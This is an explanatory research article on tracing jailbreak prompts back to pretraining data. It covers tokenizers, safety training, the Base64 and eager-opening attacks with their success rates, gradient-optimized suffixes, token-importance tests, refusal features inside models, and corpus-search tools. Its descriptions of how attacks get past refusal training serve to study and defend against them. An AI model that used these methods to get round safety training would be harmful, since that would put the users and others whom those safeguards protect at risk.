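# Tracing adversarial prompts to the pretraining data they exploit

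## How pretraining data could leave openings for adversarial prompts

Developers build a large language model, a neural network that continues text, in two phases. In pretraining, the network learns to predict the next piece of text across a very large collection of documents, the pretraining corpus. In post-training, developers turn the network into an assistant. This includes safety training, which teaches the model to refuse requests for harmful help, though it does not reliably refuse them. An adversarial prompt, often called a jailbreak, is an input that a person wrote or a program found to make a model do what its safety training discourages. Some of these prompts contain programming syntax, words from several languages or scraps of web-page formatting, which raises the question of whether they work because of particular parts of the pretraining corpus. Tracing a prompt means looking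 for those parts and then testing whether the prompt works because of them.

### Pretraining and the tokenizer

"How do I kill a stuck process?" is an ordinary, harmless question on a computer help forum about stopping a running program. During pretraining, the model might receive "How do I kill a stuck" and assign a probability to every token, or unit of text, that could come next. The training program then checks which token comes next in the document. The penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave that token, so it is about 1.61 if the model gave "process" a probability of 0.2, and about 0.69 if it gave 0.5. Small changes to the network's weights lower the penalty, and the step repeats at every position in the corpus. In symbols, training adjusts the weights θ to minimize −Σ log p_θ(x_t | x_1, …, x_{t−1}), where x_t is the token at position t.

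The pretraining loss does not distinguish good advice from bad. It is calculated the same way for forum threads, software licenses and crime novels. The model also learns what kind of text usually follows another, such as an attempt at an answer after a question on a help forum.

The tokens come from a separate program, the tokenizer, whose vocabulary developers fix before pretraining. The usual method comes from *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units* (Sennrich, Haddow and Birch, 2015), which adapted a compression technique called byte-pair encoding. The method first writes every word in a text sample as single characters plus an end-of-word mark. It then counts all adjacent pairs, joins the most frequent pair into a new symbol, and repeats. In a toy sample of "low", "lowest", "newer" and "wider", the first merge joins "r" to the end mark, the next two build "low",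 and the fourth makes a word-final "er". The word "lower", which isn't in the sample, then splits into two known pieces, "low" and "er". The final vocabulary consists of the starting characters plus one entry per merge, so the number of merges is the only setting to choose.

In a sample with plenty of English, "kill" soon becomes a single token, while a rare name or a misspelling stays split into several. Merging can also leave a vocabulary entry unused. Sennrich and colleagues mention "safeguar", which no longer occurred on its own after a later merge produced "safeguard". Researchers use the term "under-trained token" for a vocabulary entry that rarely or never appears in a model's training data.

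A tokenizer and the model that uses it can be trained on different text. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI whose training data are fully public and whose tokenizer derives from one that OpenAI made. A string can therefore have its own token without being common in the model's training data.

The Olmo 3 pretraining corpus holds 5.93 trillion tokens, of which 76.1% come from web pages, 13.6% from academic PDFs and 6.89% from code on GitHub. Most of the rest is mathematical text, and encyclopedias make up 0.04% of the corpus. Parts of a corpus defined by source or type, like these, are called corpus slices.

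### What safety training adds

After pretraining, the model can continue "How do I kill a stuck process?" in many ways, including with a second question or a complaint about the computer. Post-training narrows this range. Olmo 3's post-training has the three stages that are now common. Supervised fine-tuning keeps the next-token objective but applies it to example conversations. Preference tuning trains the model to favor the better of two responses to the same prompt. Reinforcement learning rewards whole responses that pass a check or that a judge rates highly.

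A good training example for the question about the stuck process gives a plain answer, while one for a question that opens with the same four words but goes on to name a person gives a refusal. Safety training has to teach this distinction through examples, and the examples have gaps. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) describes a pipeline that creates some of these gaps by prompting a model to write a refusal for each harmful request, having a second model check it, and dropping requests that yield no acceptable refusal. The data can also contain too few harmless requests, in which case a model starts refusing a whole topic, including questions about stuck processes.

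In the supervised stage of Olmo 3's chat version, the three safety datasets hold about 110,000 of the 2.15 million prompts, or 5%. The pretraining mix contains 3.87 billion documents, or about 35,000 for each safety prompt.

One explanation for why a small amount of post-training can redirect so much pretraining is the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that pretraining supplies nearly all of a model's knowledge and post-training merely brings it to the surface. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil et al., 2026) makes this measurable as the length of the shortest program that brings a given model to a given score. On some tasks, a 151-kilobyte program was enough for strong performance. With a model that had only been pretrained, reaching the best scores could take megabytes or gigabytes, and post-training cut that by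 several orders of magnitude. The tasks were mathematics, translation and instruction following, so the result applies to refusal only by analogy. It still suggests that if post-training mostly changes which abilities are easy to reach, abilities that safety training never touched remain in the network.

### Human-written and optimized prompts

People found the early adversarial prompts by hand, through role play, odd formats and ordinary persuasion. *Coercing LLMs to Do and Reveal (Almost) Anything* (Geiping, Shu and colleagues, 2024) lists logical appeals and threats among the methods that carry over from human psychology. Such prompts are usually readable, so a reader can guess why they work.

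Optimized prompts come from an automatic search for the sequence of permitted tokens that minimizes a loss averaged over the contexts in which the prompt might appear. The loss is typically low when the model gives high probability to a continuation fixed in advance. Gradient-guided methods narrow down the candidate tokens using the model's derivatives, which estimate how the loss would respond to a change in the input. These methods need access to the weights, although prompts found on open models sometimes work on closed ones as well. The loss doesn't account for readability, so the results often look like noise.

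Geiping and colleagues found recognizable patterns in the apparent noise of prompts optimized against Meta's Llama 2 chat models, released in 2023. These included pieces of programming commands, switches between languages, unclosed brackets and under-trained tokens. Resemblance to code is weak evidence that the prompts work because of code in the pretraining data, and the models are long out of date, but observations like these make tracing worth trying.

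### The hypothesis and its two failure types

Pretraining covers far more kinds of text than safety training does. A model may therefore understand a request in a form unlike any of its refusal examples, and may answer it. Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) gave an early statement of this idea in *Jailbroken*. They called it mismatched generalization, meaning that safety training fails to extend to a domain where the model is capable.

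Their strongest example was Base64, an encoding that turns any data into a string of letters, digits and a few symbols. They took 32 harmful requests from the developers' own safety tests. GPT-4 answered 3% of them in plain text and 34% in Base64, while Claude v1.3 answered none in plain text and 38% in Base64. The smaller GPT-3.5 Turbo answered only 3% of the Base64 requests and produced unclear output for 91%, apparently because it could not decode the text. The vulnerability seems to come with the ability to decode Base64.

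Wei and colleagues named a second type of failure, competing objectives. Developers train a model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and be safe, and a prompt can make these aims conflict. One family of attacks gets the model to begin its reply in an eager tone. A refusal seldom follows such an opening in ordinary text, so what the model learned in pretraining favors continuing with an answer. GPT-4 gave harmful answers to 22% of the requests under this attack, and to 6% when the experimenters replaced the eager opening with a neutral greeting.

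When a prompt exploits mismatched generalization, a search of the corpus might locate the part that safety training missed. Prompts that exploit competing objectives depend on a pattern that probably runs through most of the corpus, so deleting any one part might change little.

Wei and colleagues also argued that making models larger would not solve either problem. The conflict between objectives comes from the training objective itself, which in the published method for GPT-4's predecessors included terms that keep the model close to its pretrained state. Safety training must also cover each new skill a model gains. They concluded that safety mechanisms need to be as sophisticated as the model they protect.

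The attacks worked, and the comparison with a neutral greeting shows that the wording mattered. But the explanation of the Base64 result assumes that the models had learned Base64 from their pretraining data and that their safety data contained none, and nobody outside the companies could check either assumption. Wei and colleagues conceded that closed models limited them to "indirect confirmation". Their results also count against the simplest version of the hypothesis, in which any unusual form of prompt will work. Replacing letters with similar-looking symbols got harmful answers from GPT-4 on just 9% of the requests and from Claude v1.3 on none. Refusal spreads beyond its training examples, and the hypothesis does not by itself predict how far.

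Later work supports the general claim that safety training can fail to cover all of a model's abilities. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) refines this claim by considering which domains of language each stage of training covered. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) reports that attacks a model resists one at a time can succeed in combination. *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms* (2026) finds that current frontier models trained to refuse in text do not always refuse when controlling a robot, though it used one wording per task and few trials per condition. None of these papers connects a failure to a particular document in a corpus.

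Post-training also complicates the search. Olmo 3's chat version was trained on about 329,000 coding prompts in its supervised stage, three times the number of safety prompts. If a code-like prompt gets past the model's refusals, the tendency to help with code may come from that stage rather than from GitHub, in which case a search limited to the pretraining corpus would miss the source.

### Presence, association and causation

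Statements that a prompt "comes from" some kind of data can mean three things of very different strength.

The weakest claim is that the string occurs in a slice of the pretraining data. An exact search settles this if the corpus is public and the search covers the text the model actually trained on. Olmo 3's developers, for example, collected 137 billion tokens of code and repeated much of it, so the final mix contains 409 billion. A count in the collected pool would understate how often the model trained on a repeated line. The search result proves little either way. A corpus of trillions of tokens contains most short strings somewhere, and a long optimized prompt is unlikely to appear verbatim in any document, though its fragments may be common.

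Association is a stronger claim: the string occurs more often in the slice than elsewhere, and in contexts that fit the behavior. Frequency can be measured with an enrichment ratio, which is the string's frequency in the slice divided by its frequency in the whole corpus. The maximum ratio depends on the size of the slice. In the Olmo 3 mix, it is about 14.5 for GitHub code but only 1.3 for general web pages, so raw ratios from different slices are not comparable. Checking the contexts requires reading the documents. A fragment that tends to precede text carrying out an instruction fits an attack that gets instructions carried out, but a fragment that appears in a page footer needs another explanation. Both checks also need comparison strings of similar length and rarity from prompts that failed, because the enrichment may only reflect a general property of unusual strings.

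A slice of the pretraining data causes a weakness if removing the slice would remove the weakness. Counting documents cannot show this. Influence functions, which estimate how much each training document contributed to a response, can narrow down the documents that might be responsible. The direct test is to change the data, pretrain again, apply the same safety training and compare how often the models fail to refuse.

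One such pair of models is not enough, because a difference between two single runs could be chance. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, applied the same safety training to small models from 25 data recipes, with three pretraining runs for each recipe, and found that changing only the random start and data order changed which prompts succeeded. The test also has to distinguish a model that refuses from one that no longer understands. A model pretrained without code might stop complying with code-like prompts because it cannot read them, much as Base64 prompts failed on GPT-3.5 Turbo. Its non-refusal rate on those prompts means little unless it can still answer harmless requests in the same form.

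## Finding which tokens in a prompt do the work

Tracing an optimized prompt begins with working out which of its tokens affect the model's response. The whole prompt seldom occurs in any document, so a researcher has to look up smaller pieces of it, and many of its tokens are filler, meaning that the response hardly depends on which token is in that position. Filler appears because the automatic search that writes the prompt usually has a fixed number of positions and must put a token in each. If one of those tokens is a stray bracket, looking it up will return a great many documents, much of them code, even though the bracket has little effect on the response.

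### The deletion score

The simplest test removes one token and measures how much the model's output changes. Melamed, McCabe and Huang (2025), in *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models*, turned this test into a number, the deletion score (their own name for it is "influence score"). To compute it for token i of a prompt p, they sample n continuations d_1, …, d_n from the model given the full prompt. They then compare the probability of each continuation under the full prompt with its probability under p_{−i}, the prompt without token i:

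s_i = (1/n) Σ_j [log P(d_j | p) − log P(d_j | p_{−i})]

This average estimates the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. A score of zero means the deletion changed nothing, and the score has no upper limit.

One of their examples comes from a small model trained on children's stories. The natural prompt was "Tom was nice and they played together in the grass." The search found a replacement that begins "Bee Squeak Dickie paw" and ends "pinched waved glanced dancers." The replacement reads as nonsense, but the model continues it much as it continues the sentence about Tom. Deleting the final full stop gives a score of 16.23, deleting "Bee" gives 2.75, and deleting "dancers" gives 0.74. With natural logarithms, a score of s means the continuations become e^s times less likely on (geometric) average, which is about 11 million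 times for the full stop, 16 times for "Bee" and twice for "dancers".

The full stop probably scores so high because the sampled continuations begin a new sentence. Without it, the model has to continue from "dancers", where a new sentence is very unlikely. The full stop in the natural prompt also scores high, at 14.80, compared with 7.65 for "Tom" and 2.13 for "played". A high-scoring token therefore isn't always worth looking up. Full stops occur in almost every document, so finding them in the corpus does not narrow down the source.

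### Influential tokens and rare tokens

Melamed and colleagues gave the story model a tokenizer whose vocabulary was 46,137 whole words, so that its prompts would contain no word fragments. They also studied 17 open models with ordinary tokenizers, from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2, Pythia, Qwen2.5 and SmolLM2 families. These models had 135 million to 3 billion parameters, and eight were assistants. For each open model, they took 1,200 natural prompts from four datasets and searched for a garbled imitation of each. They kept the imitations whose KL divergence from the original was at most 10. This left 532 to 1,156 imitations per open model and 2,043 for the story model.

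In these prompts, the top-ranked token typically had far more influence than the rest, and low-ranked tokens had almost none. Punctuation was the largest group among the top-ranked tokens in the base models, which have only been pretrained. Nouns were the largest group at every lower rank, and at the top rank in the assistants. Natural prompts showed a similar pattern, so the importance of punctuation and nouns is not unique to optimized prompts. The grammatical labels are rough because they come from software designed for real sentences.

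To find out how rare the tokens were, the experimenters needed the pretraining data, which they had for only two models, the story model and Pythia-1.4B. In both cases the optimized prompts used rarer tokens than the natural ones. They also used their tokens more evenly. Ordinary text leans heavily on a few words such as "the", and normalized entropy measures how far a set of prompts departs from that habit:

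H = −(Σ_v q_v log q_v) / log V

Here q_v is the share of token v among all the tokens in the prompts, and V is the number of different tokens. The value is 1 if every token appears equally often and falls toward 0 as a few tokens make up more of the total. For the story model, it was 0.897 for optimized prompts and 0.710 for natural ones. For Pythia-1.4B, it was 0.934 and 0.799, respectively.

The comparison doesn't establish that optimized prompts work through rare tokens, because it included every token in the prompts, regardless of deletion score. The most influential token is often a punctuation mark, which is common in any corpus, so much of the rarity may come from tokens with little influence. A fairer test would compare the corpus frequencies of tokens with high and low deletion scores.

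Melamed and colleagues built these prompts to imitate ordinary prompts rather than to defeat refusals, so their study is good evidence about how models process garbled text but can't show which tokens overcome safety training. An imitation has to convey the whole topic by itself, which may be why nouns matter so much. In a suffix attack, where extra tokens follow a harmful request, the request already states the topic in plain words, so the suffix only has to prevent a refusal. The study also relied on one search method, and its largest model is tiny by 2026 standards.

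### Filler tokens and the last token

*Evil twins are not that evil* (Rakotonirina, Kervadec and colleagues, 2024) uses a stricter task. Each ten-token prompt had to make a model produce one exact continuation, which the same model had earlier generated when given a Wikipedia passage. The main results come from 208 such prompts for Pythia-6.9B. The researchers deleted tokens one at a time, keeping a deletion only if the continuation stayed the same, until they could delete no more. Rechecking after each deletion matters when two tokens have the same effect. Each can then have a low deletion score because the other is still there, even though the prompt needs one of them.

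About 73% of the prompts could be shortened, by an average of 2.6 tokens. Digits, punctuation, code fragments and characters outside the basic English set were more likely than words to be unnecessary. They made up 46.6% of the deleted tokens but only 24.1% of those that remained.

Next, the experimenters tried each of the 10,000 most frequent tokens in the Pile, Pythia's public training corpus, in every remaining position. For 76.4% of the tokens, at least one substitute left the continuation unchanged. Half the tokens had 15 substitutes or fewer, but the average was 303 because some had a very large number. When a token had few substitutes, they were usually related to it, such as "Irish" for "Ireland". Rakotonirina and colleagues call such tokens key tokens, and use "filler" for tokens that can't be deleted without changing the continuation but that many unrelated tokens could replace.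 A filler token can have a high deletion score even though its identity is irrelevant, so looking it up in the pretraining data would mislead. A trace therefore needs a replacement test as well as a deletion test.

The last token was the exception, since the experimenters could hardly ever delete or replace it without ruining the continuation. Most pairs of neighboring tokens inside the prompts never occur in the Pile, but the pair formed by the prompt's last token and the continuation's first token was about as frequent there as a pair from natural text. The last token seems to lead into the continuation in a way the model learned from ordinary documents. The order of the other tokens also matters, because shuffling them while keeping the last one in place still ruined the continuation. This is a reason to search the pretraining data for short runs of tokens rather than single tokens.

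Other evidence suggests that there is less filler than this. Melamed, McCabe and colleagues (2023) introduced the imitation prompts and the KL measure in *Prompts have evil twins*. They replaced each of a prompt's first six tokens in turn with a marker for an unknown word. This generally affected optimized prompts more than natural ones, and in several model families almost all tokens of the optimized prompts had some effect. The two results are compatible because KL divergence is sensitive to small shifts in probability that don't change the most likely continuation, and because an unknown-word marker is itself an unusual input. Rakotonirina and colleagues also found that they could delete a larger share of the tokens in natural prompts (61%), although those prompts were about four times as long.

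The amount of filler varies with the model and the purpose of the prompt. In OLMo-7B-Instruct, a model with post-training, only 0.4 tokens in ten could be removed on average. *Mask-GCG* (Mu, Ying and colleagues, 2025) could remove an average of just 0.2% to 10.5% of the tokens in suffixes optimized to defeat refusals in the older Llama 2 and Vicuna models. Real attacks may contain less filler than imitations do, though a deletion test does not detect tokens that merely hold a place.

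### Which tokens matter when a jailbreak succeeds

The deletion score can badly understate a token's effect on refusal. Suppose a model always answers a prompt, but with one token deleted, it refuses half the time and otherwise answers as before. Every sampled answer is then half as likely, so the token's score is log 2, or about 0.69. That is lower than the score of "dancers" in the nonsense prompt, even though deleting the token turns half of the answers into refusals. For an attack, the natural measure is the change in the non-refusal rate, the share of sampled responses that are not refusals. Researchers can also look inside the model for activity that leads to refusal.

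Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, measured how tokens in a prompt change activity inside the model. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that breaks a model's internal activity into many separate features, some of which people can interpret. Yeo and colleagues identified features that cause refusal in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. They then added a suffix to a harmful request one token at a time and recorded how much the activation of these features fell. In one example, it fell sharply after a single word that framed the request as fiction.

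They also compared successful and failed attempts to reword harmful requests so they looked innocent. When the rewording worked on Gemma, the refusal features were 73% weaker than for a plainly worded version, and 18% weaker when it failed. In Llama, the drops were 40% and 10%. This links the drop to success and not merely to odd wording. It is less clear that the method picks out the right tokens, since those with the largest effects looked plausible in Gemma but less so in Llama. The suffixes were also readable phrases, so the results may not apply to prompts that look like random text.

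A more exacting method starts from a jailbreak that has already succeeded. Kumar and Ahuja (2026), in *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models*, looked for the smallest set of internal changes that would restore the refusal, each adjusting one feature at one token. They recalculated the best next change after every step to account for interactions between tokens. In Llama 3.1 8B, about six changes were enough on average, while earlier methods usually failed even after 20.

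In the early layers, the changes fell mostly on the words and punctuation of the user's message. By the middle layers, they fell almost entirely on punctuation and on chat-template tokens, the fixed markers that separate the user's turn from the assistant's. These markers are the same in every conversation, so the difference between a refusal and an answer must come from information the model has carried over to them from earlier text. A change at a punctuation mark may likewise reflect a cause elsewhere in the text. Kumar and Ahuja judged refusal by the first token of the response, a shortcut they found sometimes fails. They also describe interpreting the features in early layers as slow and error-prone.

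Template tokens matter for noise-like suffixes too. Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025), in *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, studied more than 1,000 optimized suffixes on Gemma 2 2B. When they blocked the flow of information from a suffix to the template tokens just before the response, previously successful attacks consistently failed. Blocking the flow from the suffix to other parts of the text only occasionally made attacks fail.

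Researchers can also measure how much each token contributes to a model's activity without altering the prompt. An attention head moves information between token positions, and its output is a sum with one term for each token it reads from. *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) uses this sum to separate the contribution of the attack wording from that of the original request. The attack wording appeared to suppress one group of heads, while another group continued to respond to the harmful content. This suggests that the model still recognizes the harm under some attacks, but the attack interferes with the step from recognition to refusal.

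All this work identifies which prompt tokens influence a model, but none of it connects those tokens to training documents. Models also usually learn the role of template tokens during post-training rather than pretraining.

### Why an automatic search may favor rare tokens

If rare tokens do turn up in successful attacks, the search method may be the reason. Most tokens in a tokenizer's vocabulary are rare in the corpus, because a small number of common tokens make up most of any text. At positions in the prompt where almost any token would work, a search over the whole vocabulary will usually end with a rare one. This would produce both the rarity and the high entropy that Melamed and colleagues measured in 2025, even if the model responded to rare and common tokens in the same way.

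Melamed and colleagues propose a different reason, that rare tokens may be under-trained and so give the search a stronger signal. The model represents each token as a list of numbers, called an embedding, which training adjusts using a signal called the gradient. *TIDE* (2026) estimates that the embedding of a token seen about a million times in training accumulates at least 100,000 times as much gradient as that of a token seen once. *Rare Tokens Degenerate All Tokens* (2021) found rare and frequent tokens in separate regions of the embedding space. A gradient-guided search estimates the benefit of swapping one token for another from the difference between their embeddings, so a token whose embedding has an unusual position or length could look promising for reasons unrelated to its use in documents.

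Whether this favors rare tokens depends on the model. In models of program code, *STRATA* (2020) found that the rarest and the most common tokens have short embeddings, while tokens in between have longer ones. Short embeddings could weaken the signal from rare tokens, the opposite of the proposed effect. Researchers would have to measure the bias in each model they trace.

One experiment suggests that imitation prompts do not need strange tokens. Melamed and colleagues (2023) removed about 15,000 of the 32,000 tokens from the search, leaving only those that occurred in a sample of English. The resulting prompts had fewer odd characters and worked about as well. They came closer to the original prompt in 56% of comparisons with those from the unrestricted search, which was not a significant difference. The same may not be true of attacks on refusal, but a similar restriction would test it.

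### Control strings

Deletion scores, like corpus frequencies, need a baseline for comparison, and natural prompts of the same length provide one. Without it, the influence of punctuation would look specific to optimized prompts. The lengths must match because a long prompt has more unneeded tokens, which complicates comparing the 61% of tokens deleted from natural prompts with the roughly 20% deleted from optimized ones.

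Testing random strings shows how much of a prompt's effect comes from the mere presence of unusual text. Some strings should use tokens drawn uniformly from the vocabulary, which will be mostly rare, like the tokens left over from a search. Others should use tokens drawn in proportion to their corpus frequency, which will be mostly common. If an optimized prompt has no greater share of rare tokens than the uniformly drawn strings, its rarity needs no further explanation.

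When the optimized string contains ordinary words, it is also useful to test a shuffled version of the text. In *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs*, Duan, Zhao and colleagues (2025) rewrote short passages as garbled text and asked models questions about them. Five models not used in the search answered 98% of the questions correctly from the natural passages, 80% from the garbled ones, and 54% from the passages' own words in random order with symbols inserted. The models could therefore get much of the garbled text's meaning from familiar words, which fits the paper's finding that models filter out irrelevant tokens and infer the meaning from the rest.

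The most informative controls are optimized strings that failed. They come from the same search as the successful strings, so they share a bias toward certain tokens, but the model still refused the request. Ben-Tov and colleagues compared optimized suffixes, both successful and failed, with random strings, arbitrary facts, formatting instructions and handwritten prompts, all attached to the same 30 harmful requests. The optimized suffixes contributed over 1.5 times as much as the others to the model's internal state just before it responded, and the successful ones tended to dominate that state most.

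Failures are easy to collect, because even the strongest suffixes in that study worked on only 20% to 60% of the requests. The same suffix can therefore be compared across requests where it succeeds and requests where it fails. Its corpus frequency is the same in both cases, so frequency alone can't explain the difference. Across different suffixes, it is useful to compare the high-scoring tokens of the successes with those of the failures. If both sets are equally rare, the rarity probably comes from the search and not from a weakness that the pretraining data left in the model.

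## Counting a string in an open corpus

After finding which tokens in a prompt affect the response, a researcher can count how often those tokens occur in the pretraining corpus, alone and in short runs. Reading through trillions of tokens for every query would take far too long, so search engines built for this purpose sort the corpus once in advance and can then return a count in a fraction of a second. Outsiders can get exact counts only for open corpora, because they can only estimate what a closed corpus contains.

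### Suffix arrays

A suffix array is a list of every position in a text, sorted by the text that starts there. Take a corpus of ten tokens, "how to kill a process and restart a process safely", with positions numbered from 1 to 10. The suffix at a position is everything from there to the end, so the suffix at position 9 is "process safely". Sorting the ten suffixes alphabetically gives this table:

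| Rank | Start position | Suffix | Token before it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | a process and restart a process safely | kill |
| 2 | 8 | a process safely | restart |
| 3 | 6 | and restart a process safely | process |
| 4 | 1 | how to kill a process and restart a process safely | (none) |
| 5 | 3 | kill a process and restart a process safely | to |
| 6 | 5 | process and restart a process safely | a |
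| 7 | 9 | process safely | a |
| 8 | 7 | restart a process safely | and |
| 9 | 10 | safely | process |
| 10 | 2 | to kill a process and restart a process safely | how |

The suffix array is the column of start positions: 4, 8, 6, 1, 3, 5, 9, 7, 10, 2. The program doesn't need to store the suffixes because it can look them up in the corpus. The last column matters only for a compressed kind of index.

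Every occurrence of a string is the beginning of some suffix, and sorting puts suffixes with the same beginning next to each other. To count "process", the program first looks at the middle of the list. The suffix at rank 5 begins with "kill", which is alphabetically before "process", so the program rules out ranks 1 to 5. The suffix at rank 8 begins with "restart", which is after "process", so only ranks 6 and 7 remain. Both suffixes begin with "process", so the count is 2. The suffixes that begin with "a process" are at ranks 1 and 2, and the array gives their positions as 4 and 8. The string "kill a stuck process" would belong between ranks 5 and 6, but no suffix begins with it, so its count is zero.

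Each comparison halves the part of the list left to search. Finding one end of a block takes at most four comparisons for a corpus of ten tokens and about 40 for a corpus of a trillion. The length of the query barely affects this number.

### Infini-gram and the corpora it covers

Liu, Min and colleagues (2024), in *Infini-gram*, applied suffix arrays to corpora of trillions of tokens. Their index uses seven bytes per token, two for the token itself and five for its entry in the suffix array. Indexing RedPajama, an open corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens, took about 10 terabytes of disk space and 48 hours on one machine with 128 processors. The index stays on disk, so searching it needs little memory and no graphics processors. A count in RedPajama takes less than 20 milliseconds on average, even for a string of 1,000 tokens.

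Researchers can add and subtract a string's counts from separate indexes. If one index covers a whole corpus and another covers only its code, subtracting the second count from the first gives the count in everything else. The index also records each document's source and web address, so researchers can see where individual hits came from.

In mid-2026, infini-gram's *API Endpoint* listed the full training data of three open models from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), at 4.61 trillion tokens each. The other large corpora were DCLM-baseline (4.34 trillion tokens), Dolma v1.7 (2.60 trillion), RedPajama, the Pile (383 billion) and C4 (198 billion). The three models are one generation older than Olmo 3, whose corpus was not listed. At seven bytes per token, an index of Olmo 3's 5.93 trillion tokens would take about 42 terabytes.

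The service had answered over 800 million queries by October 2025, according to *Navigating the Ocean of Language Model Training Data* (Liu, 2025). It remains in use. Ai2 (2026) reported in August that a group at Stony Brook University was using it to trace distinctive language in books flagged as AI-written.

*INFINI-GRAM MINI* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) shrinks the index to 44% of the size of the text. It keeps one in every 32 entries of the suffix array and replaces the text with a compressed form of the last column in the table above. To count "a process", the program starts from the end of the string. The token "process" is at ranks 6 and 7, and the token before it is "a" both times, so the count is 2. To extend the string to "kill a process", the program moves to the ranks of "a process", which are 1 and 2, and finds "kill" before only one of them, so the count is 1. The real index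 uses bytes instead of words.

Saving space makes counting slower. Counting a string of up to 10 bytes takes at most 0.4 seconds, but a string of 1,000 bytes can take 25 seconds. In mid-2026, infini-gram mini's *API Endpoint* listed DCLM-baseline, the Pile and seven monthly releases of Common Crawl, from January to July 2025. Common Crawl is the public web archive that supplies most pretraining text. Its releases show what was on the web, though no model necessarily trained on all of it.

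### OLMoTrace

Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025) built OLMoTrace, a tool that uses infini-gram to match a model's response to the model's training data. It first finds every passage, or span, of the response that appears word for word in the data. A span can't begin or end partway through a word, contain a full stop or line break except at its end, or lie inside a longer matching span.

A response of 458 tokens, the average in the OLMoTrace test, has about 105,000 possible spans. OLMoTrace avoids searching for each one by using the sorted order of the suffixes. For example, if the response contains "kill a stuck process" and the training data are the ten-token corpus above, the search ends between ranks 5 and 6. The suffix that shares the longest beginning with the phrase must be one of these two neighbors. Here it is rank 5, which shares "kill a". One search from each starting position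 is therefore enough to find the longest match there, so the whole response needs only about 500 searches.

Many matches are ordinary phrases, so OLMoTrace next multiplies the corpus frequencies of the tokens in each span and keeps the spans with the lowest products. These tend to be long or to contain rare words. The number of spans kept is 5% of the response's token count, or 23 for the average response. During development, the team tried keeping the longest spans instead. Switching to the product raised the share of first-listed documents that a judging model rated relevant from 57.1% to 64.3%.

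For each remaining span, OLMoTrace retrieves up to ten excerpts from the training data, choosing at random if there are more. It merges overlapping spans and repeated documents, then ranks the documents by BM25, a standard score for how well a document's words match a query, which here is the user's prompt plus the response. Finding the spans and retrieving the excerpts from 3.2 billion documents took 4.46 seconds on average over 98 conversations.

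In one of Ai2's own examples, a model gave incorrect information about its knowledge cutoff, the date after which it has no training data. The team used OLMoTrace to find fine-tuning examples that contained the error, according to The Decoder's *Everyone can now trace language model outputs back to their training data*. A search of the pretraining corpus alone would have missed those fine-tuning examples. All the post-training data make up about 0.03% of the tokens OLMoTrace searches.

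The explanation is plausible because ordinary web pages are unlikely to state a particular model's cutoff. Confirming it would still require retraining the model without the examples. Liu and colleagues warn against treating the documents that OLMoTrace retrieves as causes of a response.

### Searching for an adversarial prompt or its response

OLMoTrace is a poor fit for optimized prompts because its rules are designed for fluent text. The spans it selected in the test conversations averaged 10.4 tokens, and an optimized prompt seldom shares a run that long with any document. The rules about line breaks and partial words would split or discard formatting and word fragments that may matter to the attack. For a 20-token prompt, the 5% limit leaves a single span. The final ranking also places documents about the topic of the request higher, but the most informative document may be one that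 uses a fragment of the prompt in an unrelated context.

It is better to count the pieces directly with infini-gram. A prompt of 20 tokens contains 210 runs of neighboring tokens, including single tokens and the whole prompt. Counting them all takes about four seconds at 20 milliseconds each. The deletion and replacement tests then help decide which counts to examine.

OLMoTrace works as intended when the query is the model's response to the attack, but the documents it finds don't explain why the attack succeeded. A document that shares wording with a harmful answer may be where the model learned the facts or the phrasing, and the model would have that knowledge even if it had refused.

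The first few words of the response are more closely tied to the decision to answer. However, an eager opening is common in helpful conversations of all kinds, so it will match many post-training examples regardless of the prompt. One control is to send a harmless request in the same form and trace that response too. Matches shared by both responses probably come from the assistant's usual style.

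Neither search covers the boundary between the prompt and the response. Rakotonirina and colleagues found natural token pairs there, but mainly in a model without post-training. In an assistant, chat-template tokens separate the prompt's last token from the response's first.

### How many hits chance predicts

A count means little without an estimate of how often the string would occur by chance. The simplest estimate treats the corpus as a random sequence in which each token appears independently at its usual rate. For a string of k tokens in a corpus of N tokens, the expected number of hits is

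E = N × f_1 × f_2 × … × f_k

where f_i is the frequency of token i. Apart from N, this is the same product that OLMoTrace uses to select spans.

Dolma v1.7 has about 2.6 trillion tokens. A token with a frequency of 1 in 100,000 occurs about 26 million times. Two such tokens should appear next to each other, in a given order, about 260 times (2.6 × 10¹² × 10⁻¹⁰). Three in a row should appear 0.0026 times (2.6 × 10¹² × 10⁻¹⁵), so most strings of this kind will not occur at all.

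Zero hits are therefore informative for the pair but not for the triple. The probability of finding none by chance is roughly e^−E, where E is the expected count. For the pair, E is 260, so this probability is practically zero. If the pair never occurs, something must keep the two tokens apart. They may belong to different languages, or the tokenizer may always merge them into one longer token. For the triple, zero is the expected result and gives no information about where the prompt came from.

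A string's absence starts to be informative when the expected count E is about 3, because the probability of finding no matches by chance is then 5%. In Dolma, a pair of equally common tokens reaches E = 3 when each occurs about 2.8 million times. Each token in an equally common triple would need a frequency of about 1 in 9,500, which is high for the rare tokens in many optimized prompts.

Most pairs of neighboring tokens in Rakotonirina and colleagues' prompts do not appear in the Pile. This could mean that the prompts combine tokens in unnatural ways, or just that the tokens are rare. In a corpus of that size, E is 38 for two tokens that each have a frequency of 1 in 100,000, but only 0.38 if each has a frequency of 1 in a million. Deciding between the explanations therefore requires the frequency of each token.

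A single hit is also far below the expected number for the pair. For the triple, it is about 385 times the expected number, and the probability of getting at least one by chance is 0.26%. But a hit is weaker evidence than this probability suggests when a study searches for many strings. A 20-token prompt contains 18 triples, so 1,000 prompts contain 18,000. If all the tokens had this frequency, chance would produce about 47 hits. A researcher who reported only the hits would be listing chance matches as apparent sources.

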